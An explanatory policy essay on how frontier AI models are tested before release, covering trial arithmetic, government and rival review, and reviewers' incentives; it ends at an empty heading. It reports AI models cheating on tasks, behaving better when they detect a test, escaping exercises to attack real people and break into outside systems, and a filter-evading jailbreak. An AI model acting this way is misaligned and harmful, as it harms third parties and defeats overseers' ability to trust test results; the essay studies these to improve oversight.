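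Researchers who have a model's weights can change what happens inside it and watch the effect. A summary also titled *Evaluation Awareness* describes such an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test, the model became more likely to help people misuse it. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and the model still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without suppression.

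A developer is unlikely to give a competitor its weights. It could run experiments of this kind at a rival's request and send back the results, but the rival would have to trust the company it was checking. Government testers sometimes get more than API access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, for example, mentions non-public configurations and data from Anthropic's filters.

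### How many trials would it take?

If a model does something harmful with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that the behaviour never appears in n trials is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small, a tester needs roughly 3/p trials for a 95% chance of seeing it.

A long agent task is expensive to repeat thousands of times. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) the model reads and $40 per million it writes. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so it might read 5 million tokens and write 500,000 over a long task. One trial would then cost $60. The table uses that figure and assumes that each trial lasts eight hours and that the developer allows 20 at a time.

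| How often the behaviour appears | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 43 | 13 | $780 | 8 hours |
| 3.1% | 96 | $5,760 | Under 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About $180,000 | 50 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About $1.8 million | 500 days |

The top row comes from the incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute ran Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times without Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A competitor with the same set-up would very probably have seen this on its first day. Serious misbehaviour can be common enough for a short test to find if the tester puts the model in the right situation.

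At the other end of the table, a frontier developer could easily afford the trials, but providing the computing capacity would be harder. To fit 30,000 of these trials into two weeks, the developer would have to run more than 700 at once for a single reviewer while preparing its own launch. Anthropic's fast mode generates text up to two and a half times as quickly at double the price. Even if it sped up every part of the task by that much, running all 30,000 trials 20 at a time would take about 200 days.

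The API bill also excludes the cost of making the test. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on unpublished software flaws. Each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks would happen a hundred times a day if customers gave the model a million tasks a day. Some failures are much rarer in testing. Anthropic found three break-ins among 141,006 runs in July, or one in 47,000. At that rate, a rival running 10,000 trials would have had a 19% chance of seeing at least one. The figure is a rough guide, because those models got online only through a mistake in the set-up. Anthropic has since put the number of incidents at four, and a further search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million suspicious transcripts,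 found no others as severe.

The same arithmetic limits what a clean result can prove. If all 43 of the British runs had gone well, the true rate of misbehavior could still have been as high as 6.7%, since a model that misbehaves that often has a 5% chance of completing 43 trials without doing so. If a rival finds a problem and the developer fixes it, the rival has to start a new set of trials. Ninety-six clean trials after the fix would suggest a rate below about 3%, which may not be low enough if the problem is that the model breaks into other people's computers. A two-week testing period should leave time for this second round.

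Rivals could pool their results. If seven competitors ran 96 trials each, together they would have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that appears once in about 225 trials, but only if they were all looking for the same thing. The trials should also differ from one another, because running one task 30,000 times shows very little about how the model behaves on another.

A skilled tester looking for a jailbreak, though, changes the prompt after each failure and follows up whatever nearly worked, rather than sampling blindly. This is how the British testers could beat safeguards within hours. For this sort of work, ten good people may find more in a week than automated trials would in a month. The numbers in the table apply mainly to things a model does unprompted, which are harder to provoke on purpose.

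### When the model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs when the institute examined it before release. A model can consider that possibility without being sure of it or behaving differently because of it.

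Anthropic uses a stricter measure. Its investigators look inside the model for signs that it treats a situation as a test and lets this influence a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A rival with only an API could not have produced the figures, because it could count only the occasions when the model mentioned a test. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model does not always do so.

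In at least one experiment the effect was large. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work, tested only one task, and calls the result tentative. If it holds, a tester would need 8 trials to be 95% sure of catching the cheating when Fable 5.2 has no sign that it is being tested, and 42 when it does. A model that behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test would pass any number of trials.

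*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the other direction. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially, for the better if the description was right and for the worse if it was wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly tended to show the largest gaps.

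A rival reviewer could therefore miss a fault that the model hides because it has inferred what the tester is looking for, or record a false one because the model has misinterpreted an unfamiliar exercise. Reviewers could reduce both errors by using ordinary-looking tasks, ideally copied from real work, and by checking the reasoning traces to see how the model interpreted the task. But companies may be unwilling to give a competitor tasks drawn from their own customers' work.

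Bad behaviour in a test still matters when the model suspected it was being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the British hacking exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A rival reviewer should therefore give much more weight to a reproducible failure than to a clean record.

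Specialists disagree about how to interpret a model's good behaviour, even with much better access than a rival would have. Anthropic and UK AISI both investigated the Mythos 5 incident and found that model the most aggressive of those they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because those models noticed the test.

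### What a short window misses

Independent testers already struggle to get the week or two that Musk has in mind. In July 2026, some told Axios that they now had days with a model before release, down from weeks. Companies often make testers share a single API connection with a usage limit, which they reach before they can run a thorough evaluation. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, says the problem is that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Two weeks of access would be of little use without a guaranteed minimum number of requests.

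Some evaluators are moving towards longer work inside companies. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a plan for its staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices, three times as long as Musk's upper limit. Their task covers only one part of the company's testing, namely how well its own tests detect things like deception and manipulation.

A review just before launch also starts too late for some dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own testing, and others had reached the internet in May while still in training. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims will already do harm at these stages, and that release is no longer the barrier that matters. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns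 that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records that, after the summer's incidents, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

UK AISI has suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life. If rivals did this, they would have access to half-finished models, which would reveal more about how a company trains them. It might be more realistic to give rivals access when the developer first lets its own staff use the model widely, and again before launch.

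Testing can cause harm too, if the tester's own security is poor. UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the Mythos 5 incident, tightened limits on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It was not ready to resume most of its work until the end of September, nearly two months after reporting the incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A competitor could not build such a set-up within a two-week review, so it and every other company taking part would need one in place beforehand.

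The model customers use may also differ from the one rivals examined, because a developer can adjust the filters or update the model after the review ends. Under the July version of Musk's plan, a modest upgrade would not get a review. Yet in peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 responded to signs of a test quite differently from Fable 5.1, one minor version earlier.

New tools can matter as much as a new model. Mythos 5 could attack real people in the British exercise because the testers had given it internet access, and OpenAI's agents coordinated by leaving messages on an internal software service. A tester sending single questions through an API would have seen neither behavior. Rivals should test models as agents, with a browser, a place to run code and other agents to work with, although they can't anticipate everything customers will later connect to them.

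Leaving rivals' access open after launch would help, because they could repeat their tests whenever the developer changed the model or added a major tool. Ordinary customers can test a public model only with its filters on. With continued access to the unfiltered version, a rival could check whether the model itself had changed. The rival's tests would already be written, so repeating the 96-trial series would take less than two days.

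## How does early access for government testing work now?

American developers give the government early access to new models voluntarily, under agreements with CAISI and a newer White House framework that the public can't read. The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent, but it has about eight times CAISI's budget and publishes much more. Neither country has a law that requires developers to pass a government test before launching a model. Still, in June 2026 OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks at the Trump administration's request.

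### CAISI's agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, as the trade publication MeriTalk notes. The two companies agreed to give it their major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The service points out that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include other frontier developers.

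On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. The fullest official account of the testing is *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests for capabilities that matter to national security, and developers frequently send it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other departments may take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials could base their questions on secret knowledge of weapons without sending it to a company's ordinary servers.

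By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. The total probably includes tests of released models, because the agreements cover those too.

The announcement omits the terms that would show how thorough a test can be, such as how many days CAISI gets, how many requests it can make and whether it sees a model's reasoning. It mentions "voluntary product improvements" but no duty to fix what CAISI finds.

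Musk's company agreed to government testing two months before he told The Economist that officials would struggle to judge a release. The two positions are compatible because Musk objected to officials deciding whether a model is released, and CAISI's agreements do not give it that power.

### Trump's order of 2 June

The White House began work on a more formal process after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed an order on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes it as a scaled-back version with a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

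The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), runs to three pages, and the part on testing new models takes up less than one. A developer that volunteers would go through these steps:

1. The developer asks whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides this after consulting other officials. The decision rests on a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
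2. If the model counts, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The developer releases the model to "trusted partners" that it has chosen together with the government. Organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities, could then find and mend weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the same model.
4. The developer releases the model to everyone else. The order sets no date for this.

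The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer than a month. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the text. Musk's week or two of early access for rivals would fit within the 30 days.

The order is narrower than CAISI's agreements in one respect, because it covers models based only on their hacking ability. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test that model if the developer was one of its five partners.

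It is also unclear who would do the testing. Trump's order assigns the design of the process to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It requires them to consult NIST but does not mention CAISI. If a test finds a fault, the developer has no duty to fix it, submit to a second test or delay the launch.

The Congressional Research Service said the process could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the secret threshold excludes too many models, or the review is too short. It also warned that a government store of sensitive details about the most powerful models would attract attackers.

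### The framework of 4 August

Two months later, White House staff went through the resulting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. No list of signatories is public, however, and companies that agreed at a staff-level meeting may not have signed anything.

The administration had already decided not to publish the framework, as Forlini (2026) reported that day. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

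Only part of this secrecy comes from the order. Trump classified the hacking test, and the threshold for covered models is also secret, but he did not classify the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official explaining that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Most of what is known comes from unnamed people who described the meeting for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. The table compares their account with the official text of the order.

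| Question | June order | August framework, as Axios describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a secret threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; neither term has a clear definition |
| How early? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | A 30-day review, preferably of a nearly finished model |
| Who reviews it? | The NSA's director decides which models count | Officials from several offices |
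| How do they protect it? | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insiders and intellectual property | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs |
| What follows a bad result? | No provision | Nothing reported |

The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. It leaves out open-weight models, which a developer can't patch or recall. It reportedly also includes a promise that nothing in it restricts an open model after release. A restriction would achieve little by then, though a month of testing beforehand could have helped considerably. The exemption has a commercial reason, since American open models compete with Chinese ones that no American official reviews. But it means the government has chosen to focus its testing on the models that are easier to withdraw.

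Officials asked for models as close to public release as possible. This makes the results more relevant to what customers will use, but the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own tests, well before any such review would begin. The limits on employees' access might help if they apply to the developer's staff as well as the government's. They would then restrict internal use during the review, when an untested model may already be running with access to the company's own systems. Limits that apply only to government staff would protect trade secrets.

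The voluntary accord that developers signed at the White House on 29 September is even looser. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the government has not said how it will check compliance, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published in November.

The same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. CAISI became CAISSI, but its job of arranging tests with industry has not changed, judging by NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

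### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through government testing in June and July 2026, before the framework existed. OpenAI began discussing the release with officials before 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Altman spoke on 24 June to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

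The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI complied on 26 June with a preview for about 20 partners, but objected publicly. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It argued that the delay kept the best tools from ordinary users and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI also said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", and it did not predict that such previews would stop.

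CAISI tested the model while the partners were using it. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them, according to Quartz (2026). He said Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had clearance to release the model, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

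The White House disputed that account. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July quotes an official as saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This seems to conflict with Lutnick's reported wish for the whole government to have approved the release.

CAISI has not published its findings, and neither it nor OpenAI has said what the concerns were or what OpenAI changed. In its own published assessment, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model fell below the highest danger level in its safety framework. Without CAISI's results, outsiders can't tell whether the two weeks of testing made the model safer or only confirmed what OpenAI already knew.

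The sequence also differed from the one in the order, under which the government finishes its review before the partners get the model. With GPT-5.6, 20 organisations were using the model before CAISI had finished. This gave OpenAI some revenue and feedback during the wait, but if CAISI had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had to take the model back from customers.

Events inside OpenAI show how little this kind of review can cover. The alert of 27 June and the takeover that staff discovered on 5 July both happened during the preview. CAISI was examining the product OpenAI meant to sell, and testing it would not have revealed what other agents were doing on OpenAI's own network.

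### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up its institute in November 2023. The institute gets access to models through agreements with developers, and this access can go further than an ordinary customer's. It is not a regulator and has no power to demand a model or delay its release.

It did some of its early work with the American institute. In late 2024 the two institutes published reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports covered biology, hacking and the models' ability to do software and AI research. They compared each model's scores with those of other models, so readers could see how much more capable the new model was.

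The best evidence that government testing improves products comes from the developers. In September 2025 Anthropic described giving British and American testers several prototypes of its safeguards before deployment, in versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic then restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, not just that jailbreak.

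OpenAI published a similar account the same month. British testers had started examining OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, about two months before the launch of ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports about weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and some led to engineering fixes or further training of the filters. OpenAI had given them versions of the models without the usual refusals and let them read the reasoning of its internal safety monitor.

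CAISI also found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, although only after launch. It had received early access to learn how the system worked. An attacker could have combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent to control the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

These accounts are biased because both companies chose which successes to describe, and neither listed findings it had decided to ignore. They are still more informative than anything either government has published about GPT-5.6. Anthropic's case suggests that the work was productive because the testers saw several versions of the safeguards and talked to the engineers frequently, instead of receiving a finished model just before launch.

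The British institute has continued to publish while CAISI has gone quiet. In 2026 the institute reported its own mishap with Mythos 5 and later published findings from its pre-release test of Mythos 5.2, so it still had early access to at least one leading American model that autumn.

But the institute's access is not guaranteed. eWeek reported that Anthropic had kept another new Claude model from it until after release. The American framework could be another obstacle. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it is unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, and Britain did not respond to questions. If Britain does not qualify, developers that follow the framework might have to exclude the better-funded of the two testing bodies during Washington's review. If it does, its testers could start at the same time as the other partners,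 up to a month after the Americans.

### Do officials know enough?

Musk's argument for rival review depends partly on his claim that officials without deep technical understanding can't judge a release. The record of the two institutes suggests that their testers do have that understanding. They found flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic had missed when testing their own safeguards, and the British team has beaten the safeguards of every system it has examined. The NSA has decades of experience in breaking into computers and protecting them, and knows things about hostile states' methods that a competitor would not.

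Government testers make mistakes, as the British institute did with Mythos 5. But OpenAI and Anthropic made comparable errors in the same months, so the incident is poor evidence that rivals would have been more careful.

CAISI's limited resources are a much better reason for doubt. It receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press story, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. At the API prices used earlier, a single search for behaviour that appears once in 10,000 long tasks would cost about $1.8 million, almost a fifth of CAISI's annual budget. CAISI may not have to pay full price for access, but it also has to pay staff. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that it sees some value in the testing.

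CAISI has also lost leaders and other staff. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned a few months later. By November the head of NIST was also running CAISI. Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead CAISI to soften its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

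CAISI's work is harder to assess now because the administration told it in June to pause its public reports while officials carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November it was still publishing nothing. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote a letter asking for the reports to resume. He argued that CAISI's published findings help outside researchers and make businesses aware of security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

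Publication also lets other specialists catch a tester's errors. Under the June order, the NSA's director helps to set the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider has the means to notice a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work and take no money from the developers. This would slow reviews, but the centres have secure facilities and suitable staff.

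Musk has a stronger case about the people who make the final decision. The three officials Altman named are political appointees, and Lutnick and Bessent both came to government from finance. They depend on what CAISI, the NSA and OpenAI's own engineers tell them. A capable testing team can't stop an official from misreading its results or giving more weight to something else, such as the race with China.

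Musk's plan would not remove this weakness. If a developer ignored its rivals' warning, he wants the rivals to ask the government to limit the release. Officials would then need their own technical team to judge whether the rivals were right, because the developer would dispute the warning and every company involved would have money at stake. Cutting government testing in favour of rival review would leave officials with less expertise when Musk's plan relies on it most.

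### When does a request become a licence?

Several critics argue that the voluntary process is already compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, noting that the government had acted against Anthropic's models and then OpenAI's within weeks of the order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Conner, reaches the same conclusion from the left. Conner thinks the restrictions on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. He mainly objects that the president can restrict models in secret and without rules from Congress.

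The White House replies that the order forbids compulsory licensing. The order's wording is weaker, stating only that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a licensing requirement. The testing provisions therefore do not create one, but they also do not limit the government's other powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, ten days after Trump signed the order. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a real licensing scheme would need a statutory basis and that courts would quickly stop one without it.

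It is unclear whether OpenAI had a choice, because nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. It had been cooperating with officials before the action against Anthropic and might have agreed anyway. But by the time the request came, its leaders had seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market, and a company in that position would need great confidence to refuse. For the largest American developers with closed models, the process now works much like an informal licence.

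Developers have complained more about unpredictability than about testing itself. OpenAI wanted a repeatable process, and Altman told staff that the arrangement for GPT-5.6 was not the company's preferred long-term approach. Axios reported before the August meeting that companies also wanted to know early whether a model still in development would be covered. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described the policy as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". Within a month, the government had restricted Anthropic's models after launch and OpenAI's before launch, using a legal order in one case and a request in the other.

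Some of this was predictable while officials were still writing the framework. There has been a common document since August, which may have made reviews more consistent, but only the companies that have seen it can judge whether it has. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish it, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company approaching the frontier would have to guess whether it needs to set aside a month for testing, while its larger competitors already know.

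An informal licence may also be easier to abuse than a formal one. Without public criteria, the government could favour one company's release over another's and call both decisions technical. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company, according to Quartz. If the government took a stake, it would be reviewing models from a company it partly owned and from that company's competitors. The government is also a large customer. Three days after the June order, Trump told the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

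A developer that thought a delay was unfair would have few ways to challenge it. The June order creates no rights enforceable in court, and a company that has agreed to a request may have no formal decision to appeal. Conner wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, provided the government discloses the action and the developer can challenge it in court.

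## Can competitors be trusted to raise honest alarms?

Competitors have good reasons to find faults in one another's models, but weaker reasons to report them accurately. A company could raise a false alarm to delay a rival's launch. Companies that expect to review one another for years could also learn to overlook one another's faults. Musk's claim that "competitors can keep each other honest" therefore depends on deterring both kinds of dishonesty.

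Companies can judge a rival fairly when little is at stake. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI concluded that Claude's apparent weakness against jailbreaks was largely due to errors by OpenAI's own grader. But Claude was already publicly available, so withholding this finding could not have delayed its launch.

Reviewing a rival's model before release would be a harder test of honesty. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, one day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. Under Musk's plan, SpaceXAI might have had to decide whether to object to OpenAI's model while preparing to launch its own. According to *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026), a Washington Examiner article, Musk wrote that week that he would never cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt it badly, "even as a competitor". He may well mean it, but a review scheme has to work for companies that don't trust him.

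### When does a false alarm pay?

In a simple model, a dishonest reviewer gains b by delaying a rival's launch with a false alarm, and loses c if others discover that the alarm was false, which happens with probability q. The reviewer keeps b even if it is caught, because the delay has already happened. On average it gains b − qc, so it benefits from a false alarm when b is greater than qc.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a two-week delay is worth $50 million to the reviewer, exposure would cost it $200 million in lost business and legal claims, and the chance of exposure is 10%. The expected penalty is $20 million, so a false alarm earns the reviewer $30 million on average. The table shows how the result changes as the scheme adds safeguards one at a time.

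| Arrangement | b | q | c | Average profit from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review, with a private warning | $50 million | 10% | $200 million | $30 million |
| Twenty more reviews to come | $50 million | 10% | $400 million | $10 million |
| Reviewers must also show their evidence | $50 million | 40% | $400 million | −$110 million |
| A neutral judge also rules within two days | $7 million | 70% | $400 million | −$273 million |

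In the second row's scenario, the other companies would exclude a reviewer caught lying from twenty future reviews, each worth $10 million to that reviewer. This doubles the penalty but leaves the false alarm slightly profitable, because the reviewer probably won't be caught. Repeated lying would be riskier. With a 10% chance of exposure each time, a company that raised five false alarms would have a 41% chance of being caught at least once.

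Requiring evidence makes a larger difference. If the reviewer has to hand over its prompts and the model's answers, the developer and the other reviewers can repeat the test. They could publish most results, but they should share a working jailbreak or instructions for a weapon only with a few specialists until the developer has fixed the problem.

A quick neutral judge is more likely to catch a false alarm and shortens the delay that makes one profitable. Cutting the delay from fourteen days to two reduces the reviewer's gain from $50 million to about $7 million. The judge would need access to the model and enough technical staff to repeat the tests that quickly.

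A delay could be worth far more than $50 million to a competitor. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June 2026. If a badly timed shutdown moved 1% of that to a competitor, the delay would be worth about $9.7 billion to it, and even with a 40% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $24 billion to deter a false alarm. A company that thought it was close to winning the whole market would also care less about losing its place in future reviews.

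Heavy penalties could also deter honest reviewers, who can make mistakes, from raising alarms. Under the terms in the last row, a reviewer that is 70% sure it has found a serious fault would face an expected penalty of $84 million for the 30% chance that it is wrong. It might wait for more proof and run out of time. The scheme should therefore punish reviewers for inventing or hiding evidence, but treat an honest error reported with full transcripts as a normal part of testing.

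### When does silence pay?

Retaliation can make silence more profitable than honesty or lying. Suppose again that a delay is worth $50 million to the company that raises the alarm but costs the delayed company $80 million. The delayed company loses more than its rival gains because some of its customers wait and others go to a third company.

Now imagine two developers that review each other's models every few months. If each reports the other's real faults every time, each gains $50 million and loses $80 million per round, for a net loss of $30 million. If both stay quiet, neither loses anything. A developer that breaks the silence makes $50 million in the first round, but after two rounds of retaliation it is $10 million worse off than if it had said nothing. The two never have to discuss this. One harsh review followed by another would be enough to teach them. (An explicit agreement to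 stay quiet might also break competition law.)

Eight companies would find it harder to keep quiet than two, since any one of them can speak up. But the company that speaks up faces the retaliation alone, while all of the developer's competitors benefit from the delay. It can't easily hide, because the developer can see in its logs which reviewer sent which requests. If a neutral body ran all the reviewers' tests through a single account, the developer would find it harder to work out whom to blame.

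The scheme could also require reviewers to sign a written report on every model, including those with no serious faults, listing the tests, the number of trials and the failures. A reviewer that wanted to protect a rival would then have to leave a fault out of the report, even though the developer's logs would show that the reviewer had seen it. After an accident, an investigator or a court could compare the report with the logs.

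Government testing also makes it riskier for reviewers to stay silent about a fault. If CAISI or UK AISI finds a serious fault that seven rival reviewers did not report, the reviewers will have to explain why. Musk's reviewers would therefore have more reason to be honest if officials were testing the same models.

### Who warned the White House about Fable?

In July, Musk cited Amazon's warning about Anthropic's models as a precedent for his plan. But Amazon found the problem in a model that was already on sale. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to a small group of partners that use it to defend computer systems.

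*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the week of Thursday 11 June, Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. That Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

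This account of the calls comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon, and other reports differ on who started the conversation. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites a source who said Jassy was one of several technology leaders to raise concerns. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) mentions a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has declined to give details.

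Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the government acted after it became aware of a report by Amazon's researchers. Anthropic later reviewed that report with Amazon and officials. There is little doubt that Amazon's finding led to the restriction, but it is unclear whether Jassy volunteered it or officials asked for it.

The evidence for the Chinese hacking account is much weaker. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person, who said the White House acted "partly" because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. According to Fortune, the same outlet reported that the government suspected the group had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, but that it was unclear how officials came to suspect this or what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised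 Chinese access in their conversations. Some later coverage left out this uncertainty and gave the suspicion as the reason for the order.

Both accounts could be true, since officials who already suspected a Chinese group would have taken Amazon's report more seriously. But nobody has published evidence of such an intrusion, and Anthropic did not mention one in its explanation of 30 June.

### What did the warning lead to?

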